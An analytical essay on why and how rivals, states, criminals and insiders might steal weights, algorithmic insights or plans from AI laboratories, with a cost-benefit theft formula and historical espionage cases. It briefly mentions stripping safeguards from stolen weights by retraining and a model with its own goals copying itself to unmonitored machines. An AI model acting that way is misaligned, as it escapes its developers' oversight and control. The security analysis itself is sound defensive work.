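# How the incentives to leak, steal or spy on AI laboratories may change

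## What can be taken from an AI laboratory, and the ways to get it

Artificial intelligence laboratories build the most capable AI models. A few companies lead, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and other firms and states match their capabilities after a lag of some months. Leaders spend heavily on chips, data and researchers, and much of what they get is information, such as a file of numbers, a training method or a plan. Anyone who obtains a copy avoids the expense of producing it. A follower can therefore steal what a leader has, copy it through channels the leader leaves open, or do the research itself. Those who might take a laboratory's secrets without permission include rival firms, states, criminal groups and insiders, meaning employees or contractors who pass on or misuse information they can legitimately access.

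### What a laboratory holds

Model weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model performs well. They make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) calls them a laboratory's "crown jewels", because all the expense of training goes into producing them. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once the weights exist. Both models are old now, but weights are worth stealing because using them costs so much less than making them. Strong models have already leaked. A Meta language model leaked online in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French firm Mistral confirmed that one of its models had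 leaked.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the stage at which they apply: before and during the main training run, in later training, or when the finished model is run. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the core of this method before its inventors published it would have gained a way to improve every language model it trained from then on, though not a model to run.

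Training data is the text, images and worked examples from which a model learns. Much of it comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so a laboratory rarely has exclusive control of it. Laboratories also commission data from specialists through firms such as Mercor, a start-up that hires doctors, scientists and lawyers to help train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. After Mercor confirmed a security breach in 2026, Meta reportedly paused its work with the firm (Mint, *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*). Hackers posted samples that included workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not comment on whether anyone had reached its customers' data, so the case illustrates that outside firms hold such data but does not establish that any was stolen.

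Business intelligence covers a laboratory's plans and dealings, such as unreleased products, prospective partners and talks with governments. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with intercepting conversations or trying to, alleging that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often dealt with product plans, government engagements and commercial relationships, as well as proprietary research. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

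Spying on a rival's plans has different benefits from stealing its technology. A copy of the rival's weights saves the thief work. News that the rival has abandoned a line of research, or will release a certain product in March, helps the spy decide what to work on, but it loses most of its value once the rival announces it. In practice the two overlap, because a research insight may be only a sentence long. A recorder in a room where people discuss both strategy and research can pick up an insight as easily as a release date.

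### How weights differ from insights

The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its day) run to terabytes, so a laboratory can more easily notice or block an attempt to copy them out. An insight may take a few sentences to explain, though a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. In *Security Forecast*, a background paper to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) compares stealing 2 terabytes of weights with stealing 1 kilobyte of the past month's most useful secrets. He says the second needs about a million times less bandwidth, though the sizes he gives differ by a factor of about two billion.

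A laboratory can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but not insights, which researchers need in their code, documents, messages and heads. In October 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, a workplace chat system, through flaws in other companies' software, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI work mainly on Slack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They give the example that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

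Someone who takes the weights has a working model at once. Using it also requires knowledge of the model's architecture, some engineering skill and a little computing per answer, but Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the 2024 study of weight security, has described these needs as minor beside the cost of training. He has also said that the developer's safeguards mostly stop mattering once the weights are taken (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nobody monitors a model that runs on the taker's own machines, and further training can remove its refusals. But the taker has only that one model, and would still need a great many chips to serve it to millions of people.

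A stolen insight is directly useful only to someone with the chips, data and capable engineers to train models, although a thief without them might sell it to someone better equipped. With those resources, one insight can improve several generations of models. Insights and weights are not entirely separate assets, since close study of stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

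Stolen weights and innovations both have a shelf life, the time they stay useful before something better replaces them or others find them independently. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. Nevo thought the shelf life of weights depends on the taker's purpose. A country that wants the best model for economic competition should care that a new generation is coming, but someone who wants a model to do a particular terrible thing will not mind that the developer has a better one a few months later.

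### The routes

Intrusion means getting into a computer system, a building or a supplier without permission. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack on weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for insights. Six of the 44 are new, mostly ways of watching, overhearing or questioning people. An intruder does not have to enter the laboratory itself. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. In one, attackers in some cases reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

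A taker can also recruit an insider by payment, pressure or shared conviction, or place its own candidate in a job. When American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets, press reports put his secret pay from a Chinese firm at $14,800 a month, as SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) recounts. Nevo has offered a piece of arithmetic on why this route is hard to close. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights, and that the head of the laboratory is 98% sure of each. The chance that none of them leaks is

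0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98% is an assumption and not a measurement, and the sum treats the employees as independent of one another. It does show how quickly small doubts add up as access widens.

Some leaks are accidental, as when an employee says too much at a party or in a conference talk and a competitor hears it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted regarded such leaks as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot deal with.

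Hiring is also a lawful way to acquire insights. Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees had relatively broad access to algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. A firm that hires one of them may gain those insights even if nobody copies a file. The line between hiring and theft can be hard to draw, and the 2026 catalogue lists former employees among its attack routes.

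Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower gets a model that imitates some of the original's behaviour, but it does not get the original weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice becomes contentious when a firm distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service. Specialists disagree on how to classify distillation. RAND put it on its 2024 list of attacks on weights, whereas the 2026 study leaves it out of its catalogue of attacks and mentions it as an example of an insight.

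A developer that trails the leading laboratories may not need to take anything from them, because some strong models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights. By its own comparison, the Chinese company Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone considering a risky theft of weights therefore has to consider how much better the stolen model would be than one they can download for free.

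The remaining method is replication, which means reaching a similar capability through one's own research, with the help of published work, open models and lawful hiring. Followers have an advantage that leaders lacked, because a product on sale proves that the capability is possible. For example, once companies began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, outsiders could see the general idea and try to reproduce it.

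### Leaks to the public and sales to a rival

An insider who sells to a rival usually wants money or serves another employer or state, and both parties prefer to keep the sale secret. One who goes to a newspaper, a regulator or an outside safety expert may want a practice to change. A higher price for secrets should attract more sellers, but it has no obvious effect on people who disclose because they think a laboratory is behaving dangerously. A rival can benefit either way, since anything a newspaper prints about a model's design is free to every laboratory trying to catch up.

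Outsiders can find it hard to tell what kind of disclosure took place, or whether there was one. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, and its statement, carried in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the inquiry reportedly followed a press article on the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and that the company suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher. They deny breaking any rules. One said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an evaluation group that OpenAI itself had brought in. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out",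 according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. None of these accounts mentions a sale, so it would be a mistake to count the episode as industrial espionage, even if OpenAI's version is right.

### Grades of attacker and grades of defence

Attackers vary widely in capability. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes a defence able to withstand such attacks.

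| Class | Upper bound on people and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 likely stops them |
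| OC4 | 100 people of varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in several rows. Each of the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Insiders share a row with criminal syndicates, even though a lone employee has far less money, because RAND judges that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The budgets are not the price of each operation, because a state that already has the tools, infrastructure and trained staff can run another one for much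 less than it spent building the whole capability.

A laboratory can have different security levels for different assets. It might aim for SL4 for its weights but accept SL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Dean makes the levels more testable by specifying that a defence meets a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal them in under two months.

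### Why incentives need a forecast of their own

It would be simpler to count thefts and extend the trend. The trouble is that the public record depends on several things at once:

known successful thefts = attempts × share that succeed × share that become public

Incentives act mainly on the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 attempts, half succeed, and one success in ten becomes public. The public record then shows one theft when there were ten. If better detection made half of the successes public, the record would show five, even though nobody's reasons for stealing had changed. Better defences could lower the count even while what could be stolen became more valuable.

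Probably only a small share of attacks by the most capable attackers becomes public. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. Even when a breach is well known, outsiders may not learn what was taken. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, intruders had undetected access to government departments and large companies for about 14 months. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the full content of what they took is still unclear, because governments keep such findings classified and companies tend to play them down. The experts were describing state hacking in general, and outsiders cannot check their testimony. It justifies treating the number of known thefts from AI laboratories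 as a minimum, but is not enough to estimate the true number.

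## A model of when theft pays better than replication

A follower that doesn't steal a capability will still reach it on its own after some months. Theft gets it there sooner and may spare it some of the research. The follower has to weigh these benefits against the cost of the operation, the chance that it fails, and the penalty if the follower is identified. A short formula combines these factors. Most of its inputs are unknown, so it is more useful for finding out which inputs matter than for estimating the value of a particular theft.

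### Building the formula

Start with a theft that is free, certain to succeed and impossible to detect. Let v be the monthly value of a capability to someone who can use all of it, and u the share of it that the taker can actually use. Let L be the lag, here the number of months the taker would need to match the capability by its best alternative, and d the number of months from the decision to steal until the stolen item works. The taker then has the capability L − d months early, and this head start is worth

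u × v × (L − d).

A theft that takes longer than the alternative gains no time, so the head start cannot be less than zero. The formula therefore uses max(0, L − d), the larger of zero and L − d.

The next term to add is S, the research spending that the theft saves. S includes only money that the taker would otherwise have spent. A firm that would have waited for a free open-weight model has an S of zero, and its L is the length of the wait.

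Real thefts can fail, so the benefit counts only with probability p, the chance of success. The taker pays the cost of the operation, C, whether or not it succeeds. There is also a probability q that someone identifies the taker, who then suffers a penalty F. F covers fines and lawsuits, and also sanctions, lost customers and anything else that follows from exposure. Altogether:

gain from theft over replication = p × (u × v × max(0, L − d) + S) − C − q × F

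If the result is positive, theft pays better than replication for a taker who cares only about the average financial outcome. A cautious taker would want a larger margin.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The taker has a 30% chance of success and could use half of a capability worth $500 million a month. The theft takes three months, saves no research spending and costs $10 million. The chance of identification is 50%, and the penalty is $200 million. Each month of head start is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $500 million = $75 million on average. The cost and the expected penalty together come to $10 million + 0.5 × $200 million = $110 million.

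If the taker could match the capability by itself in four months, theft gives it a one-month head start, and the result is $75 million − $110 million = −$35 million. If matching it would take twelve months, the head start is nine months and the result is $675 million − $110 million = +$565 million. The taker breaks even with a head start of 110/75, or about 1.5 months, which it gets if matching the capability would take about 4.5 months.

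This calculation does not include the model's total value. Even a capability worth $6 billion a year is a poor target for a follower who will soon have it anyway. Followers in AI tend to be some months behind, and in the example theft becomes worthwhile at a lag within that range.

The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the lag at six months.

| Change to the example | Gain from theft | Break-even lag |
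|---|---|---|
| None | +$115 million | 4.5 months |
| p falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | +$2.5 million | 5.9 months |
| v doubles to $1 billion a month | +$340 million | 3.7 months |
| d falls from three months to one | +$265 million | 2.5 months |
| S rises from zero to $300 million | +$205 million | 3.3 months |
| C rises from $10 million to $100 million | +$25 million | 5.7 months |
| q falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | +$195 million | 3.4 months |
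| F rises from $200 million to $1 billion | −$285 million | 9.8 months |

Halving u has the same effect as halving p. Unlike the other variables, the saving S can make theft worthwhile without any head start if it is large enough. In the example, S would have to exceed $110 million / 0.3, or about $367 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a saving of that size is conceivable. But few followers would cancel their own research programme because they had stolen one model, so the real saving is probably much smaller than the stolen model's cost.

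### What a taker can do with weights and with insights

The training cost of a model is a poor guide to how much money a thief could make from it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that he calls hastily written, Banerjee finds several of the possible motives for theft weak. He doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to the stolen model over the internet, as its developer does, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Suppose that a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $4 on computing, while the thief, with fewer and worse chips, spends $12. At the market price, the thief loses $2 on every million tokens it sells, although it paid nothing for training.

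An unreleased model that beat everything on the market could be an exception. Banerjee expects the victim would then release its own best model and undercut the thief. The victim could also prove whose model it was, for example by training the model beforehand to respond unusually to a secret phrase and then typing that phrase into the suspected copy. Selling access in public therefore earns little and also raises q.

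Banerjee guesses that selling the weights themselves to another state might bring $100 million or more. He is sceptical of this too, since the buyer would face the same obstacles as the thief and would gain little if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. He also thinks that, apart from the architecture, weights reveal little about how to build the next model. But if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, a thief could prompt it for trade secrets.

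Banerjee takes more seriously the motives that do not depend on customers. A taker could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. It could also use an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, in which case L and v may both be unusually large. An activist might publish the weights out of conviction. Banerjee also lists the possibility that a model with its own goals copies itself to machines its developer does not monitor. The formula helps little there, because nobody knows what u and v would mean for such a system.

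Stolen weights can be used as they are, whereas a stolen insight gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage" in building further models. A stolen insight therefore often acts through S, and it can do so more than once. According to estimates they cite, the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell nearly threefold per year.

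Suppose a follower lacks a year's worth of these improvements and has to spend $300 million on a training run that would cost a better-informed firm $100 million. Stealing the missing methods saves $200 million on that run, and another $200 million on the next one if the follower would not have found them by then. With a total saving of $400 million, the theft in the example yields 0.3 × $400 million − $110 million = $10 million, even if the follower gets no model sooner.

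How often an insight produces this saving depends partly on its transferability, meaning how easily it carries over to other kinds of model, chip and task. A trick that works only on one company's chips is worth little to a firm that uses another's. The insight's shelf life also matters, because the saving stops once somebody publishes an equivalent method that the follower could use for free.

The taker's supply of chips, data and skilled engineers limits u for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a taker without enough of them could still use an insight to close one specific gap, without rebuilding a whole system. Tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and never write down, may be a further limit. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from about the end of 2024, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, asked whether advances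 in AI are more like recipes or like know-how that a blueprint cannot convey. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, answered with the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. He said that thieves have taken ASML's intellectual property, but blueprints are not enough because technicians learn to run the machines from other technicians. He thought this might apply less to AI because the field is much younger. If he is right, a stolen AI method is easier to use than a stolen chip-making process, so u is higher.

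### Time, effort and the chance of success

For insights, some of the delay cancels out. A stolen training method produces nothing until the taker has trained a model with it. But a method the taker discovers for itself needs the same training run, so the run adds the same amount of time to both L and d.

*Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models when a firm would steal from a rival. Only one of two firms, the leader, can make a certain breakthrough, but either could turn it into a product. The other firm can spy on the leader. In one version of the model, the spy can break in only once, so it gains nothing if it breaks in before the breakthrough or after the product has reached the market. When each firm correctly anticipates what the other will do, the spy breaks in at a random time within a limited period, and the leader slows its research during that period.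 The leader still does as much research in total as it would without a spy, but does it later.

The formula treats p and C as fixed, but a taker can usually pay for a better chance of success. Chen and colleagues let the spy choose its probability of getting in, at a cost that rises more and more steeply. The spy keeps spending until a little more probability costs as much as it is worth. Lengthening the head start from one month to nine makes the prize nine times as large. If the cost grows with the square of the probability, the spy would then pay for nine times the probability, up to certainty. A longer lag therefore attracts more attempts and makes each more likely to succeed, so the example, which fixes the probability at 30%, understates how strongly incentives grow with L.

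In the model, a larger market reward always makes successful infiltration more likely, but it has an ambiguous effect on research. The leader has more to win, yet a spy is also more likely to be racing it to finish the product, and the loser of that race gets nothing. The leader may therefore give up on uncertain research sooner. The model carries over to AI only to a limited extent, because its spying firm cannot make the breakthrough itself, however much it spends. That firm's lag is in effect infinite, whereas followers in AI usually do catch up.

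Spying through an insider can cost very little. Chen and colleagues recount that the firm Four Pillars paid a senior engineer at its competitor Avery Dennison $160,000 over eight years, or $20,000 a year, for research documents and secret adhesive formulas. Avery Dennison found out only because it lawfully hired someone who had worked at Four Pillars. By comparison with these payments, the $10 million in the example is the upper limit of RAND's OC4 class, which includes many state intelligence agencies.

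There is no good way to estimate p for weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. It evidently does not count the leaks of 2023 and 2024 as thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts does not mean that p is zero, because successful ones may have stayed secret.

### Detection and penalties

American penalties for individuals are fairly low relative to the possible gains. A person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign entity faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million (Kao and Tadepalli, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, 2025). The prison term is a very large penalty for an employee. But if a firm or state sends someone else to steal, $5 million is only one fortieth of the F in the example, and the rest would have to come from lawsuits, lost business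 or sanctions.

At a twelve-month lag, the taker expects $675 million from the theft and pays $10 million for it, so the expected penalty must reach $665 million to deter the theft. With an even chance of identification, F must be at least $1.33 billion. If only one thief in twenty is identified, F must be at least $13.3 billion, which few firms could pay and courts would struggle to collect abroad.

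Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, reach a similar conclusion about distillation. In their model, a competitor pays an incumbent the market price for the answers it copies. Copying more answers improves the copy, with diminishing returns, but the copy never becomes as good as the original. If the incumbent can detect copying reliably, and the chance of detection grows with the amount copied, a large enough finite penalty stops the copying altogether.

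Sen and colleagues propose that, if detection is unreliable, the incumbent distil its own model and sell the cheaper version. This takes away the customers the copier hoped to win, which lowers v in the formula and leaves p and q unchanged. Banerjee expects a robbed laboratory to do much the same by releasing its best model. Sen and colleagues also model the users, who lose something when penalties work, because an incumbent with no competitor left can charge monopoly prices.

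When the victim detects a theft matters as well. The formula lets the taker keep the whole head start even if someone identifies it later. In an extension of their model, Chen and colleagues assume instead that the victim may detect the infiltration at the outset. The spy then gains nothing, and it pays a penalty only if it had got in. With their rule and the numbers of the example at a twelve-month lag, the gain is

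0.5 × 0.3 × $2,250 million − $10 million − 0.5 × 0.3 × $200 million ≈ $298 million

where $2,250 million is the value of nine months' head start at u = 0.5. That is little more than half of the $565 million that the same thief could expect if identification came late, even though failed attempts now go unpunished. For a large prize, a laboratory gains more by catching the intruder before it can use the model than by seeing it fined afterwards.

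### Where the formula fails

#### Defenders respond

A laboratory that discovers a theft will probably tighten its security, so a thief may have only one chance. Banerjee raises this possibility, though he would not be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard. If there is only one, a positive expected gain is not enough reason to steal now. Suppose a spy already has access and expects to gain $115 million by stealing now, when the lag is six months. If the spy expects the lag to be twelve months next year, stealing then would gain $565 million, provided the access still exists. The spy should wait if the chance of keeping access seems higher than about 20% (115/565). Strong incentives can therefore lead to a period in which spies have access but take nothing.

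*Economic Espionage* (Grabiszewski and Minor, 2019) finds that more counter-espionage may increase domestic research and reduce foreign theft, but that under other conditions it reduces research and increases theft. This result is theoretical and does not establish which case applies to AI laboratories.

Kao and Tadepalli compiled 164 publicly disclosed incidents of economic espionage against American firms, 80% of which benefited China. Surprisingly, the targeted firms did not file fewer patents with foreign inventors afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that the firms screened employees by perceived espionage risk. The firms may have improved their computer security, which patent and employment data would not show, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a victim will respond in every way it can.

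#### Several thieves compete

The value v depends on who else has the capability. If three states steal the same model, none has an advantage over the other two, and each may be unaware that the others have it. The risk that someone else gets the capability first is also a reason not to wait.

Economic models differ on whether spying becomes more attractive relative to inventing as a field grows. In *Inventing or spying?* (2001), Cozzi models researchers who can either produce ideas or look for the unprotected ideas of others, and finds that the relative incentive to spy rises with the size of the skilled population. In a later model by Cozzi and Spinesi, with two kinds of innovation of which spies can steal only one, the share of labour that goes into spying tends to stay constant as the population grows, so the total amount of spying increases only in step with the field. Neither model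 is about AI, and the rapid growth of AI research is weak evidence by itself that theft will become a larger share of what followers do.

#### States value more than their own revenue

If a state values harm to its rival, the formula needs another term, equal to that harm multiplied by the weight the state gives it. Suppose a successful theft costs the victim $2 billion and the state values each dollar of that loss at ten cents. The extra term is 0.3 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $60 million, which turns the $35 million loss at a four-month lag into a $25 million gain.

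Theory and data differ on how much the thief gains. *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (Whitney and Gaisford, 1999) concludes that a spying country typically benefits even when the target country defends itself, because the spying country's firms save costs and gain a strategic advantage over competitors. Two countries that spy on each other may both be better off, because the spying spreads technology between them.

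Kao and Tadepalli found large losses for victims and no matching gain for the thief. Revenue and research spending at successfully targeted firms fell by about 40% within five years, while firms that had fended off an attempt showed no such decline. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60% over a decade. Chinese exports in those sectors fell at first and then recovered, with no net increase. The researchers infer that Chinese firms could not capture the full advantage of what they took, which corresponds to a low u in the formula.

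These results do not show that theft is pointless. The data cover only incidents that became public, and undiscovered thefts may have gone better. Export figures would not reflect military benefits or gains in the home market. A state that wants to weaken a rival would also regard those results as a success. However, the revenue losses were concentrated in industries with relatively low research spending, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. AI laboratories spend heavily on research and replace their models often, so a theft may harm them less than it harmed the firms in that sample.

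States also pay for prestige. A government might spend more to get a domestic frontier model than the revenue would justify. Stolen weights are a poor way to gain prestige if the original developer can show where they came from. A stolen method that the country's own engineers use to train a model would work better, because it is much harder to trace.

### How the answer varies by taker

A large rival firm has the chips, engineers and customers to use almost anything it steals, so its u is high. It also has a lot to lose. If exposure would cost it $5 billion and the example's other numbers stay the same, the break-even lag rises from 4.5 months to about three years, and few followers that wealthy are so far behind. Such a firm can also get many insights without the penalty by hiring the people who know them. It has a reason to want a competitor's methods but very little reason to want its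 weights, because selling access to them would risk someone recognizing them. The calculation can be different for a manager or a newly hired engineer whose career would benefit from a stolen file and who would bear only a small part of the firm's loss.

A developer with good engineers but too few chips has more reason to steal. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim called stealing weights a shortcut past the tens of thousands of chips that training may take. The developer would still lack the chips to serve the public widely, and Heim described one that can serve one million users where it might have served ten million. If that cuts u to 0.1, each month of head start in the example is worth only $15 million, and the theft breaks even at a lag of a little over ten months. The developer would do better to use the model internally to generate training data or assist its engineers, which takes far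 less computing than serving a mass market.

Insights may suit this developer even better, since they let it do more with its scarce chips. Heim pointed out that fewer chips also mean fewer experiments and thus fewer discoveries, so such a developer would take longer than others to find the same methods alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example of what efficient methods can do. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing and budget. But the often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, and analysts have put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's example suggests that good methods are very valuable to a firm with limited chips, but also that such a firm can develop some of them itself, which leaves it with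 less to gain from stealing.

Major states can afford the most capable operations and have the least to fear from courts. If an OC5 operation costs $1 billion, RAND's upper limit, and the lag is twelve months, the capability would have to be worth about $815 million a month for theft to pay, with the other numbers unchanged. A state that already has the tools and people mostly gives up the chance to use them on another target, so theft makes sense only if an AI laboratory is a better target than a weapons programme or a foreign ministry.

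In April 2026, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. Lohn said the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity, where the company XBow had topped a ranking of people and firms that report software flaws for rewards. Lohn added that outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

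Lohn also mentioned that the companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities. A capable cyber power could use nearly all of a stolen list at once, because using it requires no chips and hardly any expertise in AI. The list loses value as software makers repair the flaws, which favours a quick theft over a patient one. It would be worth stealing even if China's own models were as good as the American ones, because the thief would avoid repeating the work of finding the flaws.

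A state with few chips has a simpler choice between weights and insights because it cannot train a frontier model. Insights are useful to it mainly for trade with a better-equipped ally. Weights can be useful even on a modest number of machines if the task is narrow, such as planning intrusions or sifting intercepted messages. In that case, u should measure the share of the task's value that the state could obtain, rather than the share of the world's users it could serve, and u may be close to 1. The strongest reason against stealing weights is that the state can download open-weight models without risking a quarrel with the United States.

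Criminals who steal weights for money have to find a buyer. If a group spends $1 million, the most that RAND's OC3 class allows, and has a 5% chance of obtaining weights that it could sell at Banerjee's $100 million, its expected profit is $4 million before any penalty. That profit depends entirely on a price that nobody is known to have paid, and the same people could instead attack hospitals or banks, where they know how to collect.

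Chen and colleagues examine a hacker who can sell a stolen breakthrough either to the owner's rival or back to the owner, who would pay to keep it from the rival. The higher bidder wins and pays what the other would have offered. If the two firms are equally good at developing the product, their formulas imply that the rival always outbids the owner. At the rates in one of their numerical examples, the rival pays half of what the secret is worth to it, so the hacker has less reason to break in than the rival would have if it spied for itself. These results assume that the hacker can credibly promise to sell only once. A sensible buyer would doubt that promise if the secret were a file that anyone can copy, and would offer less.

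Someone who wants to publish a model out of conviction gets no revenue from it, but the lag still matters, because releasing a model achieves little if an open-weight equivalent will appear next month. An insider with this aim may have a high chance of success and spend almost nothing, which leaves the expected penalty as the main deterrent. A person who is prepared to go to prison, or intends to take public credit, has already accepted that penalty. Restricting who can copy the weights is likely to work better against such people than threatening to punish them. Banerjee thinks it unlikely that a state would publish a stolen model, because admitting the theft would damage its diplomatic relations. A state with a secret copy would also lose if the model were published, because every rival could then download it.

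## What espionage achieved in earlier technologies

Nobody has measured how much of a stolen AI model a thief could use (u in the formula) or how long the thief would need to get it working (d). Earlier technologies offer some evidence on both. The most useful cases are the Soviet atomic bomb, whose design reached Moscow years before Soviet factories could use it, and East German industry, for which a spy agency's records survive.

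### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet intelligence received reports on the British atomic project from 1941, and later had several sources inside Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, learned from the early reports which methods the British and Americans thought promising, including making a bomb from plutonium, which a nuclear reactor produces from uranium. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and the most valuable of the Los Alamos sources, supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first bomb the Soviet Union tested, on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of it.

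Historians usually estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its first atomic bomb, a copy of an American design. The Soviet test came about four years after the first American one, so if that is right, the lag without espionage would have been five or six years. Soviet physicists also had their own design, lighter and more powerful than the copy, which they tested in 1951. That date fits a saving of about two years, but it is imperfect evidence, because work on the copy took people away from their own design and also taught them things they could use in it.

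A lack of plutonium limited how much time espionage saved, because the bomb design was useless without it. In 1945 the Soviet Union had little uranium from which to make plutonium. A team searching occupied Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov reportedly said that this find alone saved about a year, as much as the lower estimate for all the spying. The first Soviet production reactor started only in June 1948, and the project did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949, about four years after it obtained the design. In the formula, L was five or six years and d was about four.

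Soviet scientists could not be sure that the intelligence reports on the atomic bomb were genuine, so they repeated many of the calculations and measurements. Some of the most valuable information was public. The bombing of Japan proved that an atomic bomb was possible, and in August 1945 the American government published an official account of the general methods for making one.

People still refer to spying on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and at least one recent forecast about AI draws on the project's rate of spies. But a single crash programme backed by a state's whole economy is a poor guide to how much theft helps on average.

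### East German industrial espionage

Soviet spying on ordinary industry had a mixed record. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), what the Soviet Union acquired often led to technical dead ends. The effect of East German spying can be measured properly. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) linked the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, to industrial productivity in both German states from 1970 to 1989.

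The Stasi's database provides unusually good data, listing 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants in the West, according to a working-paper version of the study (Glitz and Meyersson 2017). Most informants were engineers or scientists in ordinary salaried jobs, and half of them supplied four items or fewer. State firms could order what they wanted. For example, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip in November 1986, and Stasi sources delivered parts of the order in 1988.

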